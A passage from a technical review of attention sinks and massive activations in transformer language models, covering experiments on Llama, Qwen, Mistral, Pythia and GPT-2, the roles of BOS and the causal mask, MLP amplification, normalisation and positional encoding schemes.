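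| Model | Position 16, normal | Position 16, forced | Position 1, normal | Position 1, after forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 93.1% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% | 81.7% | 72.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% | 73.4% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

In four of the models, an ordinary token in the middle of a sentence became a sink for about half the heads or more. The first token mostly remained a sink too, since a head can give two tokens more than 0.3 of its attention each. The heads seem to divide their spare attention between the two tokens. At a threshold of 0.5, which two tokens can't both exceed at the same query, the rate at position 16 falls to about 1% in both Llama models.

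The effect comes from the early layers. Forcing self-attention only in the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model, while forcing it in the middle or late layers produced almost none. The first layer alone was nearly enough in Mistral and Pythia but made little difference in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. Forcing self-attention also raised the sink rate at positions 8 and 32. By contrast, changing the rotary index of the first token's key had little effect on its sink in most of the models.

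Li and colleagues had published the same kind of test four months earlier. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B they blocked one token, at position 11, from attending to anything before it, and it became a new sink. They also tried to produce a sink without touching the attention weights. For each layer they computed the average attention output $\mu$ over many random tokens, then exaggerated one token's deviation from that average:

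$$
o'=\mu+\lambda\,(o-\mu)
$$

Here $o$ is the token's attention output before the output matrix, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to exaggerate the deviation. As $\lambda$ grew, the token drew more attention. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor, which lengthened it without changing its direction, did not create a sink. This control supports the earlier suspicion about length. The sink depends on how far the output departs from the average, and averaging over many tokens normally keeps that departure small.

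A third experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained models with 152 million parameters and added a step that rescales each head's output to a standard length. The sink on the first token largely disappeared, and the validation loss fell slightly, from 2.78 to 2.74. They take this as confirmation that the difference between positions causes the sink. But a head whose output always has a standard length cannot use a sink to keep that output near zero, and sinks might disappear for that reason alone.

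### Value-non-mixing

Forcing a token to attend only to itself fixes its attention pattern and makes its attention output a copy of its own value vector. Kiya and colleagues propose that the second effect, which they call value-non-mixing, is the one that matters.

When a text repeats the same token, a position can spread its attention over several copies without mixing different value vectors, because the copies' value vectors are identical. Kiya and colleagues built sequences of one repeated token with a single different token at position 1, 2 or 3. Positions before the different token output an unmixed value vector however they distribute their attention, while positions after it usually output a mixture.

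In Llama-3.2-3B, sinks and massive activations appeared at the unmixed positions and subsided after the odd token. When the odd token came third, positions 1 and 2 were both unmixed and apparently shared the attention. The first position's sink rate at a threshold of 0.5 was only 2% in that case, compared with 67% when the odd token came second. At the usual threshold, the first position's sink rate was 68% to 80% in the two Llama models and 42% to 55% in Qwen2-7B, depending on where the odd token was.

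The results were weaker in the other two models, with Mistral reaching only 7% to 16% and Pythia staying below 1%. Mistral had also responded weakly to forced self-attention, and it has almost no first-position sink without BOS. Pythia forms a strong sink on the first token of ordinary text, and forced self-attention gave it a second one, yet an unmixed output in a repetitive text had almost no effect. Either Pythia relies on something besides value-non-mixing, or long runs of one token disturb it in some other way. Kiya and colleagues leave the question open. Pythia differs from the other models in several ways. For example, it applies rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions.

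### Almost any token will do

If the first position works as a sink because of the mask, it should hardly matter which token occupies it. Sun and colleagues tested this by placing every token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.40% and 99.93% of tokens developed massive activations there, and they rarely did so at later positions. In Llama 2 7B, only 113 of 32,000 tokens did not develop them at the first position. The test measured massive activations rather than attention, but the two usually occur together in these models.

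The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings had stayed close to their random starting values because training had seldom updated them. So the mechanism probably does depend on the token, through some feature that training gives to nearly every embedding.

### BOS and the first position

When BOS is the first token, a sink may form there because of the BOS embedding or because the causal mask distinguishes the first position. Kiya and colleagues separated these two explanations by swapping BOS with the token at position 16 in the three of their models that use BOS.

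| Model | Sink rate at position 1, BOS in place | Position 1 after the swap | BOS at position 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% |

In the Llama models, either the first position or the BOS token can produce a sink. An ordinary word at the first position is nearly as strong a sink as BOS is there, and BOS is also a sink in the middle of a text. In Mistral, the sink mostly moves with BOS.

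Peng and colleagues removed BOS and looked at where in the network the sink weakened. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink rate over all layers fell from 94% to 89%. Excluding the first two layers, it was 95% with or without BOS. Two other Llama models showed the same pattern. This fits a two-layer circuit. BOS has a distinctive embedding, so heads in the first layer can identify it immediately, whereas an ordinary first token becomes identifiable only after the early layers have processed it. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, however, removing BOS cut the rate from 87% to 2%, and the sink did not recover in later layers.

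Whether a model learns the positional route seems to depend on what appears at the first position during training. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, varying how they used BOS.

| Training setup | Sink rate with BOS in front | Sink rate without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| No dedicated BOS token | 65% | 65% |
| BOS before each document, attention confined to the document | 83% | 50% |
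| BOS fixed at the first position | 91% | 0.05% |

In the first row, the token in front is the end-of-document marker, which stands in for BOS. The model trained with BOS fixed at the first position did not need another way to recognise that position. In the second setup, a training sequence could begin partway through a document, so the first token was often an ordinary word, and the model learned to use that too. This explanation fits all three rows, though the experiment did not test it in isolation.

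A fixed BOS also speeds up the formation of the sink. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters and found sink rates of 36% with BOS and 10% without it after 20 billion tokens. After 100 billion tokens the rates were similar, at 77% with BOS and 80% without it. They suggest that this is because the first position is trained both to serve as a sink and to predict the second token. With BOS, this prediction is the same for every text and is learned quickly, but without it the prediction depends on the first word and keeps interfering with the formation of the sink.

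If that explanation were right, dropping the prediction at BOS from the training loss should strengthen the sink further. Peng and colleagues tried this at three learning rates. The sink rate rose from 33% to 57% at the highest learning rate, but fell from 68% to 55% and from 54% to 51% at the other two. The explanation is plausible, but their experiment gives it mixed support.

Training data can move the sink away from the first position. Gu and colleagues found that when every training sequence had the same fixed token at position 2 or 3, the sink settled on that token. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that a fixed token near the start takes over the sink, but when the fixed token is at about position 16 or later, the first token is the sink again. A likely reason is that tokens before the fixed one cannot attend to it, so the later it appears, the more positions need another sink.

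One result from Gu and colleagues fits the mask account less well. When they replaced the first two tokens of each training sequence with random ones, the sink moved to position 2, with a sink rate of 14% there and 2% at position 1. Position 2 normally mixes two value vectors, so it should be harder to recognise than position 1. The mask makes the first position easy to find, but a model can evidently learn to put the sink at a neighbouring position when the training data favour it.

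### Why Mistral behaves differently

Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence on BOS to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. In a long text, the first token drops out of the window. They argue that Mistral therefore never learned to use the first position and relies on the BOS embedding instead.

The version they tested does not use sliding-window attention. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes v0.3 as v0.2 with a larger vocabulary. Its card for the instruction-tuned v0.2, *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, lists "No Sliding-Window Attention" among the changes from v0.1. In *sliding_window is null?*, Hugging Face user haili-tian compared the configuration files and found a window of 4,096 tokens in v0.1 and none in v0.2 or v0.3. The explanation could still hold only if Mistral AI built v0.2 from v0.1's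 weights and the old behaviour carried over.

It would be doubtful even for v0.1, because with a window of 4,096 tokens and a context of about 8,000, roughly half the positions in a full-length sequence can still attend directly to the first token. Gu and colleagues trained their own models with sliding windows and found that, if the window was large enough, the first token of the text still became a sink for queries whose window included it. They report similar behaviour in Mistral-7B, which also kept most of its sink on their random-token sequences. If those sequences had no BOS in front, as the description suggests, the Mistral they tested did detect the first position.

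A more natural guess is that Mistral AI trained v0.3 or its predecessor with BOS always at the first position, as in the last of Barbero and colleagues' setups. That would explain why the sink vanishes when BOS is removed. But Barbero and colleagues' model became almost useless without BOS, whereas Mistral's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Mistral evidently doesn't need a sink on the first token, at least on the 64-token texts in this test, and neither explanation accounts for that.

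## How massive activations turn the first token into a sink

The causal mask makes the first position recognisable within the first layer or two, but heads throughout the model use it as a sink. The early difference must therefore persist through dozens of layers in a form that many heads can detect. In most pre-norm models, a few extremely large values in the residual stream make this possible.

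### Four values out of 40,000

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and looked at the residual stream in the middle of the model. For a sentence of about ten tokens, the residual stream at that point holds about 40,000 numbers. Their median size was 0.2, but the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. All four were in two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

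Sun, Chen and colleagues call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. They found such values in GPT-2 (which uses learned absolute encoding), Llama (rotary encoding) and MPT (ALiBi). In GPT-2, MPT and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token had them.

To test whether these values matter, the researchers changed them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing four median-sized values did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 other texts also did no harm: perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

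The model therefore depends on these values being large, but they carry almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as biases, fixed numbers that the model adds whatever the input is. The collapse resembles the one Xiao and colleagues saw when they dropped the first tokens from the cache, and the loss of the sink probably explains it too.

The collapse does not happen in every model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 18 models with a BOS token at the start of the input. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of these models.

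| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues noticed that removing massive activations tends to do the most damage in models where the values rise sharply within the first few layers and then stay flat, though Gemma-7B is an exception. One likely reason is that the test removes the values only once, so they can recover in models where later blocks gradually add to them. A model that shows little damage may therefore still use massive activations.

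### From the second layer to the second-last

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models, block by block. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block of the second layer produces them almost entirely in one step. The middle blocks add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same coordinates. Because each block only adds to the residual stream, the massive activations stay nearly constant until the MLP block of layer 31 adds values of about the same size and the opposite sign.

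| Model | Layers | Values appear in | Values disappear in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 4 | Layers 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 4 and 5 | Layers 27 and 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Layer 7 | Layer 40 |

In all of these models, MLP blocks write the massive activations, and attention blocks sometimes help to cancel them. The cancellation probably matters because the model also has to predict the second token from the first. If the massive activations were still present at the end, the final normalisation would shrink everything else about the first token to almost nothing, and the prediction would be nearly the same for every text.

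Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace the values to one early layer in each of ten models. Their layer matches the table for Qwen3 8B, and it matches the first of the two layers listed for Qwen2.5 7B. For Llama 3.1 8B they give layer 6, but Peng and colleagues found that the first-position vectors in that model already point the same way after two layers. The length of the first token's vector keeps growing after layer 6, so the exact layer may depend on how one defines the onset.

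Shi and colleagues also removed parts of the crucial layer in Qwen3-4B. Removing the normalisation before the MLP block made the massive activations much smaller. When they removed the MLP block itself, large values still emerged in the middle of the model but then faded. They conclude that the MLP block generates and sustains the values, while the normalisation regulates their size. The result also suggests that, although the values normally start in a single layer, other blocks can partly stand in for its MLP block.

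### The MLP block as a quadratic amplifier

An MLP block usually changes the residual stream by modest amounts, so it is surprising that one can produce a value in the thousands from an input of standard length. The explanation lies in how these blocks multiply. In Llama and Qwen, an MLP block computes

$$
\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)
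$$

Here $x$ is the normalised input and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Each hidden unit thus multiplies two weighted sums of the same input. If the two sets of weights point in the same direction, the product is roughly a square, so an input that matches that direction twice as well produces about four times the output.

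Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked this out for Llama 2 7B. They observed that SiLU barely changes its input at the tokens that develop massive activations, so they treated it as the identity. Each output coordinate $k$ is then a quadratic function of the input, $x^{\top}S_k\,x$, for a symmetric matrix $S_k$ built from the block's weights. In the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of this matrix is far larger than the rest. If $s$ is the matching eigenvector, with length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$, then

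$$
\text{MLP}(x)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta
$$

The last step holds because normalisation gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The paper prints the final expression as $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which is a slip because $\sqrt d\cos\theta$ is $s\cdot x$ before squaring.

The amplifier is selective because its output depends on the square of the cosine between $s$ and the token's direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, this squared cosine averages 1/4,096 for a random direction, so a token pointing in a random direction gets an output of about $\lambda_k$. A perfectly aligned token gets $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$. Even a token with a cosine of 0.1, which is well above chance, gets only about $41\,\lambda_k$. The first token is well aligned because its attention output is unmixed.

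Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the trigger direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, so they grow together, in proportions set by their eigenvalues. The four values in LLaMA2-7B fit this well. The second is 59% of the first, and the fourth is 60% of the third, as expected if each pair belongs to one token.

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining individual hidden units in the same block. Unit 7890 has exceptionally large input weights. The first token matches those weights closely and activates the unit strongly, while later tokens hardly activate it. The unit's output weights are close to zero for most coordinates but large for a few, including coordinate 2533, one of the two where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations.

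### A coordinate that can switch the amplifier off

Treating SiLU as the identity works less well in other models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared SiLU's input and output at the first token in six models and found a close match only in LLaMA-2-7B, where their cosine similarity was 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.23. This mismatch is more of a problem for the derivation than for the mechanism. The approximation has to hold only for the few hidden units that produce the massive activations, whereas Mao and colleagues compared all the units together.

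Their own explanation also leads to a squared term. Suppose one coordinate of the input has a large value $x$, and a hidden unit gives it weight $g$ in the gate and $u$ in the other sum. If $gx$ is large and positive, SiLU leaves it almost unchanged, so the unit's output is about $gu\,x^2$. If $gx$ is large and negative, the output is close to zero. The sign of $x$ therefore determines which units are active.

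In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the important coordinate is 894 in the input to the second layer's MLP block. Mao and colleagues ran the model on five random tokens without BOS. The first token had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and less than 2 in every other coordinate. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in coordinate 894. The researchers then fed the block artificial inputs made of random numbers. Moving the largest number to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, while moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

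They call this coordinate the massive activation gating channel and found one in each of the six models, though in some it must be strongly negative to have its effect. In LLaMA-2-7B, one of the two hidden units that the channel drives most strongly is number 7890, the unit Li and colleagues had singled out.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the channel affects the sink. They ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on ten ordinary sentences, replaced only the first token's value in coordinate 894, and measured the average share of attention the token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 at the coordinate's normal value of about 8.8 and stayed there for every replacement value down to −2.5. It fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations had also disappeared.

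This is good evidence that the amplifier helps produce the sink, because changing one number at one token changes both. It is weaker evidence that the channel controls massive activations by itself. The sink stayed at full strength when the first token's value at coordinate 894 was set to zero, which is an ordinary value for that coordinate. Mao and colleagues report that the massive activations also persisted over that whole range. If so, the first token's other coordinates are enough to trigger them unless the channel's value is strongly negative.

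The remaining 0.46 is also hard to interpret. Some of it may come from short inputs, since uniform causal attention over a 12-token sentence would give the first token 0.26 on average. The rest would be attention that the first token attracts without massive activations. The measurement covers only one layer, so it doesn't show whether the sink recovers in later layers.

### What normalisation does to the first token

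Every attention block normalises its input, so no head receives a value of 2,622. RMSNorm divides each token's vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt d$, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B, so no coordinate can exceed 64 before RMSNorm applies its learned scale factors. The table shows this calculation for a first token with the two largest values found in Llama 2 7B, assuming its other coordinates have a typical size of 0.2.

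| | Largest coordinate | Second largest | Typical other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the residual stream | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| After normalisation | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.004 |
| After normalisation, if both large values were doubled | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.002 |

After normalisation, an ordinary token's coordinates have a typical size of about 1. In the first token, two coordinates stay large, while the rest, which hold nearly everything specific to the word, shrink to a few thousandths. The heads therefore receive a sparse vector with two large entries in a fixed ratio, and it is almost the same whether the text opens with "The" or "Summer". Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B. The vectors of tokens about to develop massive activations pointed in various directions before the crucial MLP block, but the cosines between them were close to 1 after it.

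Li and colleagues also measured the result after applying the learned scale factors. In the layer where the sink appears, coordinate 2533 of the first token was still about 260 times larger than the average coordinate.

The last row of the table shows that making the values even larger adds little. Once they dominate the vector, doubling them only shrinks a remainder that is already tiny. This helps explain why models can differ so much in the size of their massive activations without differing as much in their sinks.

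### A fixed key, and queries that match it

A key is the normalised vector multiplied by the head's key matrix. When only two coordinates of the vector matter, the key is a fixed combination of two rows of that matrix:

$$
k_1\approx a\,W_K[1415]+b\,W_K[2533]
$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two large entries, and the brackets index rows of the matrix. The right-hand side is the same for every text, so the first token gives each head a key bias, a fixed key that takes up attention in the same way for every input. All heads share the massive activations, but each head has its own key matrix and therefore its own fixed key.

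The value vector becomes fixed in the same way. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the part of the attention output that comes from tokens with massive activations is nearly identical across positions and prompts. A head that attends mostly to these tokens therefore adds a nearly constant vector to the residual stream, rather than nothing. It should also be easy to keep this vector small during training, because changing two rows of the value matrix shrinks the sink's value vector while hardly affecting other tokens.

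For a sink to form, the head's queries must also line up with the fixed key. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the attention scores over all heads in LLaMA2-7B and found that ordinary tokens' scores on one another are mostly negative, while their scores on tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. A slightly positive score is enough for a token to receive most of the attention weight when the other scores are well below zero.

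Heads differ in how closely their queries align with the first token's key. Li and colleagues compared each head's fixed key with the main direction of its query matrix, along which its queries can vary most, in the layer of Llama-2-7B where the sink appears. In heads where the two were closely aligned, nearly every token had a positive score on the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted queries and keys for one head with a sink and one without. In the head with the sink, the queries lay closer to the first token's key than to the other keys. In the other head, they were about equally far from the first token's key and the rest. The plots reduce 128 dimensions to two, which distorts distances, so they only illustrate the alignment.

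The timing in Llama-2-7B fits this chain of steps. Li and colleagues found that the first token's vector becomes very long at the input to the same layer in which the attention on it jumps. Shi and colleagues go further and argue that massive activations, not softmax, cause sinks. But one of their own attention maps, from Qwen3-4B, counts against this. It shows a sink already present in the layer whose MLP block creates the massive activations, even though attention runs before the MLP block within a layer. Shi and colleagues suggest that the first token already has a rigid direction by then, which the MLP block amplifies. If they are right, a distinctive direction can be enough for a sink before any massive activations exist.

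### Sinks without massive activations

Changing a finished model can't settle whether sinks need massive activations, because the model has learned to rely on whatever it has. A better test is to train new models in which large values cannot build up. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this with a series of 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models, changing one part of the design at a time. Their sink rates count sinks at any position in the first half of the input, not only those on the first token. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but the 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens they list total 10 billion.

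| Design | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, with only queries and keys normalised at the input | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Older MLP block without a gate (GELU) | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| One linear layer instead of the MLP block | 58.9% | 688 | 12.5 |
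| Attention blocks only | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second normalisation at the end of each block, which limits how much a block can write at once. It cut the largest activation to about a seventh, or 520, and left the sink rate almost unchanged. A peak that large might still count as massive under the definition from 2024. The next two rows are stronger evidence, because their peaks are 25 to 40 times smaller than the standard model's and sinks remain common.

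The most informative case is DynamicTanh, which replaces normalisation with an S-shaped function applied to each coordinate separately. A huge value in one coordinate therefore cannot shrink the others to near zero, as it does under RMSNorm. This removes the usual way of producing a nearly constant key, yet the sink rate rose to 61.0%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed from the attention patterns that the first token was still the sink, but they did not identify how the model singles it out.

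Owen and colleagues had already tried DynamicTanh in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, or from about 1,800 times the median to 26 times. Attention still concentrated on a sink, but less strongly. Both teams found that sinks survive DynamicTanh, but they disagree on whether it strengthens or weakens them, perhaps because Owen and colleagues judged from averaged attention maps instead of counting heads.

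The last three rows of the table concern the amplifier. Massive activations and sinks both appeared even in models with no gated MLP block, or no MLP blocks at all. With linear or attention blocks, the large values built up gradually over several layers and reached less than a fifth of the standard peak. The quadratic amplifier is an efficient way to produce massive activations, but not the only one.

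Large values can also occur without many sinks. Training without weight decay, which normally keeps a model's weights small, raised the peak to 12,275 but lowered the sink rate to 33.8%. The model trained only to predict positions 1,024 to 4,096 had few sinks but a peak of 38,470. Doubling the training budget of the standard model raised the sink rate to 63.3% but halved the peak to 1,848. This suggests that the size of the values does not determine the strength of the sinks.

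Shi and colleagues found that a trained model can rely on the first token's input to attention and still learn to do mostly without it. They set this entire input to zero from layer 7 of Qwen3-4B onwards, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 64.4% to 37.9%. A token with an all-zero input has a key and a value of zero, so heads could still put weight on it without adding anything to their output, but its key no longer had a direction for queries to match. Even so, fine-tuning the model with the zeros in place raised accuracy to 62.2%.

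### Why small heads have few sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied the number and size of the attention heads. Cutting the number from 32 to 8 per layer lowered the sink rate only to 37.1%, but making each head smaller removed most of the sinks. Each head in their standard model uses 128-dimensional queries and keys. The table shows the results for smaller heads, with 32 heads per layer.

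| Head dimension | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 315 | 10.8 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 2,112 | 10.3 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |

They argue that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key well apart from all the others. The fixed key takes up only one or two dimensions, which is a small share of a head with 128 but a much larger share of a head with 8. When a query in the smaller head uses a component for the sink, far fewer dimensions are left for telling ordinary tokens apart.

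Smaller heads also make the model weaker overall, which could itself reduce sinks. Poorly chosen learning rates lowered the sink rate too. One experiment partly controlled for this by keeping the total size constant, with 512 heads of dimension 8 in place of 32 heads of dimension 128. The sink rate was still only 11.0%, at a perplexity of 10.7. One of the models with a poorly chosen learning rate had the same perplexity but a sink rate of 31.8%. Head size therefore seems to affect the sink rate beyond its effect on model quality.

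### Cause, usual route and by-product

In a trained pre-norm model, massive activations are a cause of the sink. Mao and colleagues weakened the sink by changing one number upstream, and the steps from that number to the key are well understood, at least in Llama 2 7B. But massive activations don't explain why sinks exist, because models trained without the means to build up huge values develop sinks about as often. The underlying cause must be something else, and the best candidates are softmax heads' need for a way to do nothing and the causal mask, which lets them identify the first position.

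Models usually turn the first token into a sink through massive activations because pre-norm design makes these easy to produce and maintain. One early MLP block can write them, the residual stream preserves them without further computation, and every later normalisation turns them into the same simple vector. Heads in nearly all later layers can use this vector to identify the first token, which they would otherwise have to distinguish by subtler differences.

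The extreme size of the values looks like a by-product, because nothing in a pre-norm model limits them and growth beyond a certain point has no further effect on the sink. Owen and colleagues report that activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number a common 16-bit format can store, and produced infinite values during use and fine-tuning. The results for sandwich normalisation suggest that designers can remove most of this problem while still leaving heads with a sink.

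## One model trained under six positional schemes

Sinks appear in existing models with every common positional scheme, but those models also differ in size, data and training. Gu and colleagues therefore trained the same small model six times, changing only the positional scheme.

The model follows Llama's design, with 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings. Each version was trained on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Training ran for 20,000 steps of a million tokens each, or about four passes through the data. Gu and colleagues measured each version's sink rate on their usual 64-token inputs, without BOS.

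Two of the six schemes appear in this report for the first time. Sinusoidal absolute encoding adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding, whereas GPT-2 adds a trained vector. Relative bias, which comes from Google's T5 model, adds a number to each attention score that depends on the distance between the two tokens.

| Scheme | Sink rate | Heads with a sink, out of 80 | Validation loss |
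|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 20.4% | 16 | 3.81 |
| Sinusoidal absolute | 32.7% | 26 | 3.74 |
| Learned absolute | 33.1% | 27 | 3.79 |
| Relative bias | 35.5% | 28 | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.8% | 17 | 3.71 |
| Rotary | 18.2% | 15 | 3.73 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that positional encoding does not affect whether sinks form at all, and the table supports this. A model whose heads attended evenly would have a sink rate of zero at this length, but even the rotary version has sinks in about 15 heads.

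The number of heads with a sink does vary. It is about 26 for each of the two schemes that add position to the embedding, and 15 to 17 for NoPE, ALiBi and rotary encoding. This may be because a position vector makes the first token recognisable from the first layer, whereas models using the other schemes need a layer or two to distinguish it. If so, the extra sinks should be in the early layers. However, Gu and colleagues found that sinks tend to be weaker in the early layers of finished models, including GPT-2.

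The relative-bias model is a poor guide because it barely learned. Its loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 233, compared with 41 to 45 for the others. The paper's formula may explain why. As printed, it adds a bonus that grows with distance, up to 31 points, whereas T5 uses the distance to look up a learned bias. If the training code followed the printed formula, the first token always received at least as large a bonus as any other, which could also explain the high sink rate.

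### What the comparison leaves open

The differences between schemes are no larger than those from ordinary training choices. Doubling the rotary model's learning rate raised its sink rate from 18.2% to 32.2%, close to the rate for learned absolute encoding, and slightly improved the loss. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter lowered the sink rate to 2.9%. Stronger weight decay raised the sink rate from 18.2% to 41.1%, while using four heads per layer instead of eight lowered it from 18.2% to 10.7%. The best settings may differ between schemes, and Gu and colleagues report a single figure for each scheme, so the 15-point gap between rotary and learned absolute encoding may not come from the encoding.

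Model size also affects the sink rate, which was 45.1% in a billion-parameter rotary model trained by the same team. Among finished models the ranking is reversed, with 92% for the rotary LLaMA2-7B and 77% for GPT2-XL, although those two differ in much more than their encoding. A larger version of the six-way comparison would help. In September 2026, Kiya and colleagues, whose five models all use rotary encoding, still listed the influence of positional schemes as a question for future work.

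The short test inputs also favour some schemes. The models were trained on 2,048-token sequences, but the test inputs have only 64 tokens, so the first token is never more than 63 positions away. ALiBi's distance penalty is mild in most heads at that range, so the test gives little evidence of whether its sinks would persist in a long text.

### The repeated-token test

Gu and colleagues also gave trained models a single repeated token, so that the tokens differed only in position. The table compares the resulting sink rates with those on natural text and on random tokens.

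| Model | Scheme | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Learned absolute | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Rotary | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Rotary | 99% | 91% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Rotary | 97% | 75% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design of the models. Under NoPE, ALiBi and rotary encoding, the embedding contains no position vector, so every copy of the token enters the first layer with the same vector and has the same value $v$. Whatever weights a head assigns, its attention output at position $t$ before the output matrix is

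$$
\sum_{j\le t}A_{tj}\,v=v\sum_{j\le t}A_{tj}=v
$$

because the weights add up to one. The output matrix, the normalisation and the MLP block process each position separately, so they turn identical inputs into identical outputs. All positions therefore enter the second layer with the same vector too, and the argument repeats through every layer.

The attention weights then depend only on what the scheme does to the scores. Under NoPE all the visible keys have the same score, so each of the $t$ tokens gets exactly $1/t$. Under ALiBi, the distance penalty leaves the first token with the smallest weight of all:

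$$
A_{t1}=\frac{e^{-m(t-1)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{t-1}e^{-md}}<\frac1t\qquad\text{for }t>1
$$

Averaged over 64 positions, the first token's weight is at most about 0.07 under either scheme, so the sink rate must be zero. Rotary scores still vary with distance, but Gu and colleagues show that the first token's weight shrinks towards zero as the repeats continue, provided the query and key vectors stay within a fixed length.

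Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) prove the same result for NoPE in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. They add that the gradients of the query and key matrices are zero on such a sequence, so training on repeats would not teach a NoPE model to attend differently.

The usual mechanism can start even when the sink rate is zero. Kiya and colleagues ran the test on Llama-3.2-3B and found massive activations at every position, while attention spread out across the text. Every copy of the token reaches the later layers resembling a first token, because its attention output is unmixed.

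The argument does not apply to GPT2-XL, which adds a different trained vector at each position, so its copies differ from the start. Its 62% is the most informative figure in the table because the other three models could not have kept their sinks on a long enough repeat, while a model with position vectors might have learned to ignore them and rely on the causal mask. GPT2-XL evidently uses the vectors. When Gu and colleagues swapped the first position's vector with another position's, the sink moved with the first position's vector.

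*Attention Needs to Focus* repeats the test on more models with inputs such as "the the the" and shows the results as heat maps. Llama 2 and BLOOM, an open multilingual model that uses ALiBi, lose their sinks. GPT-2 and GPT-OSS keep theirs, which is unexpected for GPT-OSS because it uses rotary encoding.

The paper attributes this to the extra learned score in each of GPT-OSS's heads. The score could have this effect because it takes some of the attention, so the weights on the real tokens no longer add up to one and the proof above fails at its first step. If we ignore the rotation and suppose that the learned score equals the score of each repeated token, the first position divides its attention equally between itself and the learned score, and its output is $v/2$. The second position's output is $2v/3$, and the sixty-fourth's is $64v/65$. The copies therefore differ after one layer, and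 the first differs most from the rest.

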